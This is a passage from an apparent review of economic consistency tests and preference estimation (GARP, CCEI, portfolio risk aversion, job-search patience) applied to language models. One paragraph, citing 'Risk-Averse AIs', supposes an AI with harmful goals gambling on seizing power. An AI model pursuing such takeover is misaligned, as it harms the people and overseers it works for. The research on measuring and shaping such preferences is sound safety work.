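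To state the general rule, let pₜ be the prices in round t and xₜ the bundle bought, so that pₜ·xₛ is the cost of round s's bundle at round t's prices. The chooser directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

which means that xₛ was affordable when the chooser took xₜ. Preferences also pass along chains, so x₁ over x₂ and x₂ over x₃ together reveal x₁ over x₃. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) then requires that whenever the choices reveal xₜ over xₛ, directly or through a chain,

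pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

In words, xₜ must not have been strictly cheaper than xₛ when the chooser bought xₛ.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly the right one. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem, the choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one affordable. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) Both conditions hold exactly when there is a number uₜ and a positive number mₜ for every round such that, for all pairs of rounds,

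uₛ − uₜ ≤ mₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle and mₜ is the value of an extra dollar. For the shopper, Monday requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5m₁ and Tuesday requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5m₂. The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to a negative number, so no such utilities exist.

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over many rounds, so economists also measure how serious the violations are, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A rejected bundle counts as evidence only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of the budget, and the CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's rejected bundles each cost half the budget, so the contradiction remains at any *e* above 0.5 and disappears at 0.5, which makes the CCEI 0.5. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets this as the shopper wasting up to half of each budget through inconsistency.

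Two budgets are a weak test. If the shopper divided the $10 at random on both days, the purchases would contradict each other only one time in nine, when less than a third of the money went to the cheaper good both times. If the prices had stayed the same and the shopper's income had doubled, no two purchases that used up the money could have contradicted each other. Auditors therefore use many budgets with different relative prices. They also simulate random choices to measure the test's power, which is how often those choices produce a contradiction.

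### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds with different prices, the model divided 100 points between two goods. In the risk version, the goods were two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The other three versions paired money today with money in a month, money for the model with money for a stranger, and meat with tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

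| Average CCEI | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, other price format | GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the version. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Raising the temperature or describing the decision-maker as elderly, female or college-educated made no real difference to the scores.

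The format mattered much more. The original prompts gave prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the scores fell in all four versions, even though the budgets were identical. Scores also fell when the model had to pick one of eleven ready-made divisions. People became less consistent too, but by less. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from either condition because they could not tell whether the choices came from any well-behaved utility function.

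### Consistency from a fixed rule

A model can get a high score by following a fixed rule, without weighing anything up. A chooser who always spends 50 points on each good has a CCEI of 1, because those choices maximize the utility function ln A + ln B. Always buying equal quantities or spending everything on A also gives a CCEI of 1. Comparing the model with simulated random choosers doesn't help detect such rules.

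Chen and colleagues tried to rule out mechanical answers by checking that GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. It almost always did in the original format. But a model that always split its points equally would also pass this check, since 50 points buy fewer units of a more expensive good.

Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with a weight for one of the goods and a curvature that governs how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper one. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 and the curvature between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four versions of the task. People's curvature ranged from 0.33 for social choices to 0.98 for choices over time.

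GPT-3.5 was not splitting its points equally, which would have given a curvature of 0. However, a weight and curvature of exactly 0.5 also match a simple rule: divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, the rule puts 67 points on A and 33 on B. Using this rule in every task would explain why the model appeared to have the same attitude to risk, delay, strangers and food.

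This habit might also explain part of the format effect. When the prompt lists points per unit, dividing the points in proportion to the numbers shown buys equal quantities of both goods at any prices. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5's response to prices nearly vanished in the risk and time versions. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the unfamiliar format led the model to fall back on the "50-50 split" common in its training text. Either rule would score 1 if the model followed it exactly, so neither fully explains the lower scores. The published averages are not enough to determine what GPT-3.5 was doing, but a mechanical rule remains a serious alternative to four separate preferences.

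### Later models and expert roles

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social versions on four later models. GPT-4o (the November 2024 release) and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) averaged above 0.99 in both, and fixed options no longer lowered their scores. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 at baseline, between 0.85 and 0.94 with fixed options, and between 0.74 and 0.89 when all 25 problems came in a single message.

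The collapse under fixed options therefore seems to be a weakness of older and smaller models. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the change of price format, so it remains unclear whether trouble with that change is also a weakness of those models. In their standard version, each model could see its earlier answers, which may make consistency easier. An agent that makes each purchase in a new conversation wouldn't have that help.

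Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that giving a model an expert role can make its choices much less consistent. Wen tested OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and assigned each role through the model's standing instructions. Two versions of a basic agent had average consistency scores of 0.92 and 0.85, while an "economist" averaged 0.30 and a "biotechnology expert" 0.13. Wen attributes the lower scores to specialists pursuing the priorities of their field at the expense of overall rationality.

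There are good reasons to doubt this. GARP doesn't penalise narrow priorities, so an agent that cared only about laboratory safety would score 1 if it pursued safety consistently. A score of 0.13 is also very low. In the shopper example, it would require one good to cost about eight times as much as the other and the shopper to spend everything on the expensive one both times. It seems more likely that the model misread the prices than that it had a biologist's values. Wen's results table also lists a CCEI of 0.873 for GPT in the study by Chen and colleagues, which doesn't match the averages they published.

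Wang and colleagues found no such effect. Giving their four models personas with different occupations, ages or levels of education did not significantly change any model's CCEI. The same personas did change the models' choices in the dictator game and similar games, in about 36% of comparisons. In these models, then, a role could change the objective without making choices less consistent.

### Moral questions as budgets

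The method also works for things that have no price. In October 2024, Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models to rate five moral statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits significantly. Each model first answered freely, then completed 160 rounds in which its ratings were restricted in a way that works like a budget. In the simplest rounds, the five ratings had to add up to 12, with one of them counting double, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. In other rounds, some ratings counted down from 5 instead of up from 0. The model picked from a list of 100 sets of ratings that met the restriction.

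The scores ran from 0.17 to 0.42. They are not comparable with those from the shopping tasks, partly because a random list of 100 options may leave out the one a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored in the top 5% of that comparison, including Claude 3 Sonnet, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash.

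If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed by luck. Seven passed, so some of the models probably did have structure in their answers, but the test can't identify which. The list of passes is also a reason for doubt, because it includes the smallest version of Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, but not GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B. Several models chose "Option 1" every time, an extreme case of position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its label or place in the list. Unlike an equal split of points, this doesn't produce consistent choices here, because the option listed first changes at random from round to round.

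Seror also estimated the ideal ratings of the seven models that passed, and nearly all were close to the middle of the scale. Seror treats these estimates as secondary because none of the models satisfied GARP. Choices that are close to random could also produce estimates near the middle, so the apparent moral moderation may not reflect a preference.

### Several objectives in one model

A model that fails a consistency test might have no objective, or it might have several and switch between them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) investigated the second possibility in seven open-weight models, from Qwen 2.5 14B, released in 2024, to the recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models repeatedly chose between two items, such as two jokes or two people whom a runaway car might hit.

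The random utility model allows occasional contradictions, but it requires a language model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The language models broke this rule by more than sampling noise could explain in nearly every test, even when the wording and the order of the items stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

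A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a circle. Suppose a model uses the ranking A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third and C-A-B the rest. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind and found that they often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car questions, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while GPT-OSS 20B's required about four. On jokes, Gemma 4's choices required about three rankings and GPT-OSS's required two.

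Chawla and colleagues see this as a sign that models hold plural preferences. Their control questions give reason for some caution. When asked which of two American cities has more people, several models also gave answers that no single ranking could fit, and OLMo 3 7B's answers required almost five. That question has a correct answer, so the extra rankings can't represent different values and may come from patchy knowledge or inconsistent guessing. The same could be true of some of the moral rankings.

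Whatever the cause, a single estimated objective may not describe any of a model's rankings, just as one γ could not describe the two clusters of offers the Llama 4 models made in the dictator game.

### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using consistency tests, which don't need an answer key, to train models as well as evaluate them. A program would generate budgets, ask the model to divide them and penalise it by 1 − CCEI. It could describe each budget in several ways and pool the answers, so that a model would be penalised if its choices changed with the price format. Andrews has not tried this on a model.

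The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys ten units of A when both goods cost $1, then buys ten units of B after the price of A falls to 50 cents. The second purchase contradicts the first. But the ten units of B cost exactly the full budget in the first round, so lowering *e* even slightly removes that comparison, and the index stays at 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties, provided the model spends its whole budget.

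Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object more broadly that the penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways and that the CCEI depends heavily on how the test is designed. In their own data, from a harder test with three goods and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP. The average CCEI was 0.87, compared with 0.98 for people in the risk version by Chen and colleagues. They prefer to train on examples of consistent behaviour. After training on simulated shoppers who satisfied GARP, a forecasting model predicted real people's choices with 17% to 31% less error. That model processes series of numbers, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work for a language model.

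A model that had merely learned to split every budget equally would pass under either approach. More goods and more varied budgets would reveal more kinds of inconsistency, but not a fixed rule that is consistent with some utility function. Stricter standards for choices under risk include a test of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money explain every purchase. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models, though Buchanan and Foster use six diagnostics of their own for single choices between portfolios.

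Andrews also stresses that a consistent model can have a terrible objective. In the social version of the budget task, a model that keeps every point and a model that gives every point away both have a CCEI of 1. An auditor can use the CCEI to judge whether it makes sense to estimate an objective, but only the estimate can distinguish between these two models.

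## Choosing between portfolios: estimating risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster combine a consistency test with an estimate of the objective. In June 2026, they showed pairs of investment portfolios to twelve models and asked each model which portfolio in the pair it preferred. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual return tends to stray from the expected one. The model had to answer with a single token, A or B, so it could not reason in writing first.

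Seven of the models were open-weight: Qwen 3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Ministral 3 8B. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The oldest of the twelve came out in mid-2024 and the newest in the first half of 2026.

Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. In the pairs used to estimate risk aversion, the portfolio with the higher return always carried more risk.

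### Why choosing a token fits a random utility model

The formula that turns logits into probabilities, called softmax, matches the random utility model exactly. The proof is short. Let uᵢ be the logit of token *i* and τ the temperature. Imagine a chooser who adds a random shock τεᵢ to each logit, with every εᵢ drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, and takes the highest total. Token *i* wins if, for every other token *j*,

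εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ

A Gumbel shock falls below any number z with probability exp(−e⁻ᶻ). For a given εᵢ, the chance that token *i* beats all its rivals is the product of these probabilities. To average over the possible values of εᵢ, weight each by its density and substitute t = exp(−εᵢ). All the exponents then combine, leaving

P(i) = ∫ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, for t from 0 to infinity

where K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all tokens *j*. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula.

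This holds for every token a model produces, so it doesn't show that logits measure how much a model values something. To conclude that, Buchanan and Foster must assume that the logit of a label equals κ times the value of the option behind it, plus a constant that all options in the question share. The constant cancels when we compare A with B, so the gap between their logits is κ × (V_A − V_B). The scale κ must be the same in every question. At a temperature of 1, it is the reciprocal of the choice noise λ.

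Buchanan and Foster read this gap directly from the logits of the open-weight models. They showed each closed model 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times per order, and estimated the gaps from how often the model answered with each letter.

### Estimating risk aversion from two slopes

If μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percentage points, its value is

V = μ − ρ(σ² + μ²)

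Here ρ is the risk aversion. The formula follows from valuing each actual return x at x − ρx², because the average of x² is σ² + μ². An investor with ρ = 0 cares only about the expected return, and one with a negative ρ seeks risk. The formula is an approximation that is unrealistic for large gains. At ρ = 0.0114, the highest value in the main experiment, a return of 60% would be worth less than one of 44%.

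The next step is to fit a regression that explains the logit gap by the differences between the two portfolios:

logit gap = θ₁ × (difference in μ) + θ₂ × (difference in σ² + μ²)

According to the formula for V, the slope θ₁ equals κ and θ₂ equals −κρ. Dividing one by the other removes κ:

ρ = −θ₂/θ₁

Unlike offers in the dictator game, portfolio choices let the auditor separate the preference from the noise, because the auditor can vary return and risk independently. Buchanan and Foster picked the pairs of portfolios that best separated the two.

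They also had to deal with position bias. Each pair appeared twice, with the portfolios in opposite positions. A preference for one portfolio changes sign when the portfolios swap places, but a preference for the first position doesn't. Half the difference between the two A-minus-B gaps therefore isolates the preference:

corrected gap = ½ × (original gap − mirrored gap)

This works even if the bias varies between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

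### The estimates

All twelve models had a positive ρ. The table also lists three of the consistency scores, where 1 is perfect, and how often position decided the choice between portfolios that offered a real trade-off.

| Model | ρ | κ | Transitivity | Identical options | Dominated third option | Trade-offs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 20% |
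| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 14% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | – |
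| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | – |

Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a risky one has 12% and 35%. Then σ² + μ² is 225 + 64 = 289 for the safe portfolio and 1,225 + 144 = 1,369 for the risky one. The risky portfolio's return is 4 points higher and its σ² + μ² is 1,080 higher, so a chooser is indifferent between the two when ρ is 4/1,080, or about 0.0037.

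Qwen 3 8B is below that threshold. To one more digit, its ρ is 0.00306, so it values the risky portfolio at 4 − 0.00306 × 1,080 ≈ 0.70 more than the safe one. Multiplying by its κ of 0.311 gives a logit gap of 0.22, so it picks the risky portfolio 55% of the time. Gemma 4 is above the threshold. It values the risky portfolio at 0.82 less than the safe one, and multiplying by its κ of 1.482 gives a logit gap of −1.22, so it picks the safe portfolio 77% of the time.

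The scale κ matters as much as ρ for predicting choices. Llama 3.1 8B has twice Gemma 4's risk aversion, but its κ is so small that it would pick the safe portfolio only 56% of the time. An agent running on Llama would therefore take the risky portfolio more often than one running on Gemma, even though Llama's estimated objective is more cautious.

Economists more often report relative risk aversion, which is about 200ρ for returns near zero. By that measure, the models range from 0.6 to 2.3. Logarithmic utility, a common textbook assumption, implies 1, so none of these estimates is extreme. The saver in the opening question had to choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models would lean towards the 12% return, since a model would favour the safer portfolio only if its ρ were above about 0.017.

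The prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", so the model answers as an investor rather than as an agent investing for someone else. Its choices could differ between these two roles. Several models in the dictator game behaved very differently as players and as advisers, although the instructions for those roles also differed.

### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster ran six diagnostics before estimating ρ. Unlike GARP, each tests for one kind of failure in choices from a short list.

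Every model passed two of the tests perfectly. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model gave it the higher probability. The models evidently understood that return is good and risk is bad, so simple confusion is an unlikely explanation for their other choices. In the continuity test, one portfolio improved step by step from clearly worse than another to clearly better, and the models' preferences always crossed a point of indifference.

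Transitivity was also high. If a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. Buchanan and Foster write that the scores ranged from 0.957 to 1, but their table gives 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. At that score, about one in seven of its preference chains was contradictory. The completeness score, the share of probability that went to valid answers, was above 0.96 for every model except Llama 3.1 8B (0.90) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.76).

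The models did much worse when the list included a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. Nobody should want it, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the original two. If the odds of choosing A over B change by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f). Gemma 4's score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 means they changed by a factor of less than 1.2.

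These scores don't necessarily mean that the third portfolio affects Llama less, because a model with a small κ has small logit gaps, and its odds hardly move whatever the auditor changes. Dividing the typical shift by κ converts it into percentage points of return. By this rough measure, the third portfolio shifts Llama's valuation by about 4 points and Gemma 4's by about 2. The effect of scale also appears in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, which scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 after training with κ at 1, 2 and 4.

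### When position decides

The weakest results came from questions where A and B were the same portfolio. A model with no position bias would give each letter half the probability and score 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they almost always chose the same position.

The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that this bias can change which portfolio a model picks. This contradicts their argument that the bias has "no economic consequence" because models show it only when the two portfolios are identical. They checked how often each open-weight model chose the same position in both orders of a pair, and so picked a different portfolio each time. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects, but it happened in 14% of real trade-offs and 42% of near-ties, where the model's estimated objective valued the two portfolios about equally. Llama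 3.1 70B did it in 59% of near-ties.

A near-tie between two portfolios puts little at stake only for an investor who has the model's own ρ. A much more cautious saver could care a great deal which one the model picks.

In the example above, Qwen 3 14B's fitted preference for the risky portfolio is only 0.27 logits, while its fitted bias towards the first position averages 1.38. It would therefore choose the risky portfolio 84% of the time when the prompt lists it first and 25% of the time when it comes second. The mirrored-menu correction recovers the 0.27 and so gives a sensible estimate of ρ. But a saver who asks once gets an answer that still includes the bias, and anyone who controls the order of the list can influence the investment.

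### Different questions, wording and reasoning

To check whether the estimates depended on their choice of pairs, Buchanan and Foster replaced the selected pairs with random ones. ρ changed by no more than about 12% for any open-weight model, but the formula fit less well. It explained 48% to 71% of the variation in these models' corrected logit gaps, down from 89% to 98%. The estimated κ also rose for every model, by up to 47%. The assumption of a constant scale is therefore only approximately right, but the error largely cancels in the ratio that gives ρ.

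Wording had a much larger effect. One alternative prompt presented the same numbers as a compact list, and another replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms. In a separate test, four models explained their reasoning before they answered.

| ρ | Original wording | Compact list | Synonyms | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | – |
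| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |

Gemma 4's estimate barely changed, but Llama 3.1 8B went from one of the most cautious models to almost indifferent to risk. The most risk-averse model was Ministral with the original wording, Gemma 2 with the compact list and Llama 3.1 8B with the synonyms. In the example with a threshold of 0.0037, three of the seven models would change their preferred portfolio depending on the wording.

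The standard errors don't measure how far a different wording would move the estimates. Ministral's standard error is 0.0003, yet a change of wording moved its estimate by 0.007. An open-weight model always produces the same logits for the same prompt, so its standard error reflects only how well the formula fits the results from that one wording.

The alternative prompts may also have changed more than style, since both drop the word "your" from the description of the portfolio. Ministral's ρ fell to 0.0043 under both, so the model may have been responding to whose money was at risk. Removing only "your" from the original prompt would test this.

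Written reasoning raised κ in all four models, making their choices more decisive, but it didn't move ρ in a consistent direction. It also didn't remove position bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing a portfolio first was worth as much as adding 4 or 5 percentage points to its return when the model answered immediately, and about 14 points when it reasoned first. Buchanan and Foster suggest that models may use their reasoning to justify a choice that position has already influenced.

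### Training in a known risk attitude

To test the estimation method on a known level of risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the logit gap that a chooser with a particular ρ would have for each pair of portfolios. They added penalties to discourage position bias and shifts caused by a dominated third option. They then estimated ρ from pairs that the model had not seen in training.

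One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and an estimate of 0.000087. The other had a target of 0.0045 and an estimate of 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates, which is outside those intervals. The differences are far too small to matter to an investor, so this affects the claim of statistical precision but not the practical result.

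The training also raised the score for identical options from 0.84 to about 0.99, which shows that position bias is avoidable in language models. However, an earlier training method without most of the additional penalties recovered ρ just as accurately in a model that scored only 0.61 for identical options and 0.36 for the dominated third option. So an accurate ρ is not evidence that a model's choices are free of these problems.

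The exercise shows that the estimator works for a model that has this kind of objective. It can't show that an untrained model has one, because the trained models got the formula from their training. The unseen pairs also used the same question format as the training data, and the test with three wordings covered only the untrained models, so a trained-in ρ might be as sensitive to phrasing as Llama's original one.

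Partly for safety reasons, other researchers have tested whether risk aversion learned in training carries over to new situations. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI system with harmful goals would be less dangerous if it were risk-averse, because it would rather accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing much more. It recommends that AI companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their current systems are, which a preference audit can do.

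Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes choices and tested them on choices involving astronomically large sums. Training raised the share of safe choices from about 2% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the method. The safe option was the right answer only for a chooser so cautious that it would prefer a certain $3,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000, so a moderately risk-averse model would also have rejected it. The 2% is therefore consistent with the positive ρ of every model in the portfolio task.

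A model trained on examples may learn the format of the questions along with the preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with two Qwen and two Gemma 4 models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of each model, and trained the original to imitate that copy in open-ended situations. They then changed the test format, for example by replacing percentages with words such as "likely" or by requiring the model to act through a software tool.

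On these altered tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original question format. The Gemma models showed no such advantage. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options, the models trained on examples often put their entire budget into the gamble. As a side effect, character training made all four models favour immediate rewards more strongly. An auditor who changes one preference should therefore measure the others again.

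### Other estimates of risk attitudes

The twelve models in the portfolio task all answered without reasoning, and models trained to reason may behave differently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to maximising the expected payoff, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were much more sensitive to order. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it can't establish that reasoning models are risk-neutral in general.

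Training a model to reason is different from asking it to explain itself, so this may not conflict with the finding that written reasoning made position bias worse. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often moved further from the best expected payoff when they had to give a mathematical explanation instead of a one-sentence one. They identify training in mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the two groups.

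Their human data also show how much an estimate of risk aversion can depend on the formula. They fitted the choices of 360 people with two versions of the same theory that handled noise and losses differently. Both versions fitted about equally well, but on a scale where 1 is risk-neutral and 0 is extremely risk-averse, one gave 0.87 and the other 0.04.

Estimates of risk aversion also call for caution when the utility function fits a model's choices poorly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried many utility functions on the lottery choices of six small open-weight models. The best one predicted 94% of new choices for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but only 60% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that many studies interpret the parameters without checking the fit. In the portfolio task, the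 fit was weakest for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with a pseudo-R² of 0.43 compared with 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so Claude's ρ deserves less confidence.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports a strong tendency towards risk-taking in a Llama and an OLMo model. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result makes it unwise to treat risk aversion as a general trait of language models based on the portfolio task alone.

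The setting can also change a model's risk preferences. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses changed models' risk preferences in many realistic scenarios, but not in purely mathematical versions of the same kind of choice. The portfolio prompts are close to the mathematical form, so they may miss this effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested how seven models advise people on high-stakes decisions and found that switching between gain and loss wording affected all seven. With conversational prompts, answers to the two wordings disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for repeated answers to the same wording.

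## Accepting or refusing job offers: estimating patience

The portfolio task involves choosing the better of two options today. Many economic decisions are instead about whether to take what is available now or wait for something better. Economists study these decisions with a job search model that John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period and can either accept it and earn that wage permanently, or refuse it, collect an unemployment benefit and wait for the next offer. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) opens with this problem because it clearly shows the essential ideas of planning ahead.

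If the worker knows the benefit and the distribution of wages, the offers they accept depend on how much they value future income. Economists express this as a discount factor δ, the weight the worker gives to income one period later relative to income now. A worker with δ = 1 is completely patient, and a worker with δ = 0.5 values a dollar next period at 50 cents today.

### The reservation wage

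Accepting a wage w is worth w now, δw for the next period, δ²w for the one after that and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − δ). Refusing gives the worker the benefit b now and another offer next period. The worker should therefore accept every offer above a threshold w*, called the reservation wage, and refuse every offer below it.

At w* itself, accepting and refusing are equally good:

w*/(1 − δ) = b + δ × E[max(w, w*)]/(1 − δ)

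The E stands for the average over possible offers. The term max(w, w*) appears because next period the worker either gets an offer above w* and takes it, or gets a lower one and is exactly as well off as with w*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and splitting max(w, w*) into w* + max(w − w*, 0) gives

w* − b = [δ/(1 − δ)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

The left side is what the worker gives up this period by refusing an offer of w*. The right side is the value of possibly finding a better wage, which grows with patience.

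To infer δ, an auditor finds the wage at which the chooser starts accepting offers and solves the equation for δ. Suppose the benefit is 100 and wages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. If the chooser switches at 150, refusing that offer means giving up 50 per period, and the average of max(w − 150, 0) is about 54.2. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 50/54.2 = 0.92, so δ is about 0.48. A switch at 200 implies a δ of about 0.83. A worker with δ = 0.99 would refuse offers below about 271, a wage that only one offer in thirteen exceeds.

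When the threshold is low, a small change in it changes δ a lot. For example, raising the threshold from 140 to 160 raises δ from 0.39 to 0.57.

### How the experiment worked

Cook and colleagues gave this problem to eight of the models that played the dictator game, leaving out the two large Llama 4 models. They expected the models to be impatient, because training rewards a model for satisfying the user immediately, without many follow-up questions.

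The baseline prompt describes a worker who receives a daily benefit and a daily job offer. It gives the mean and standard deviation of wages, a fixed chance of dying in any period, and the current offer, and asks for "yes" or "no". Each question is separate and covers a single offer, so the model never goes through a whole job search. The auditors assemble its policy from the answers.

Many models immediately recognised the McCall problem in early tests, so Cook and colleagues also wrote two masked versions. In the market version, the model has one unit of a good to sell and receives offers from buyers. In the asset version, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a regular dividend, and it may exchange the instrument for a different regular payment. The dividend replaces the benefit, and a market collapse replaces death.

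Each experiment fixed one wording, one benefit, one wage distribution and one ending chance, and varied the offer across a schedule. A perfectly consistent model would refuse every offer up to some point and accept every offer beyond it. Real models make mistakes, so Cook and colleagues allowed for "trembling hand" errors, a game theory term for choosing the wrong option by accident. Their switch-point model has three parameters: the switch point, the probability of accepting below it and the probability of accepting above it.

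Cook and colleagues recognised a reservation wage only if the answers met three criteria. First, the switch-point model had to outperform a simpler one in which the chance of accepting is the same at every wage. Second, acceptance had to become more likely above the switch. Third, the error rate had to be below 50% on each side of the switch, a condition they attribute largely to "author taste".

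For the first criterion, the auditors used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters; lower is better. Suppose a schedule has 20 offers, and a model accepts one of the ten lowest and all of the ten highest. The BIC is 15.5 for a chance of accepting that switches in the middle and 30.5 for a constant chance, so the switch describes the choices much better. If the model instead accepts every offer except the fifth-lowest, the BIC is 10.9 for a constant chance and 14.0 for a switch, so the auditors find no reservation wage.

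A reservation wage may still not imply a discount factor. If a model starts accepting offers at a wage below the unemployment benefit, it is accepting permanent wages that are worse than staying unemployed forever, and no δ between 0 and 1 can explain that.

### Thresholds and discount factors

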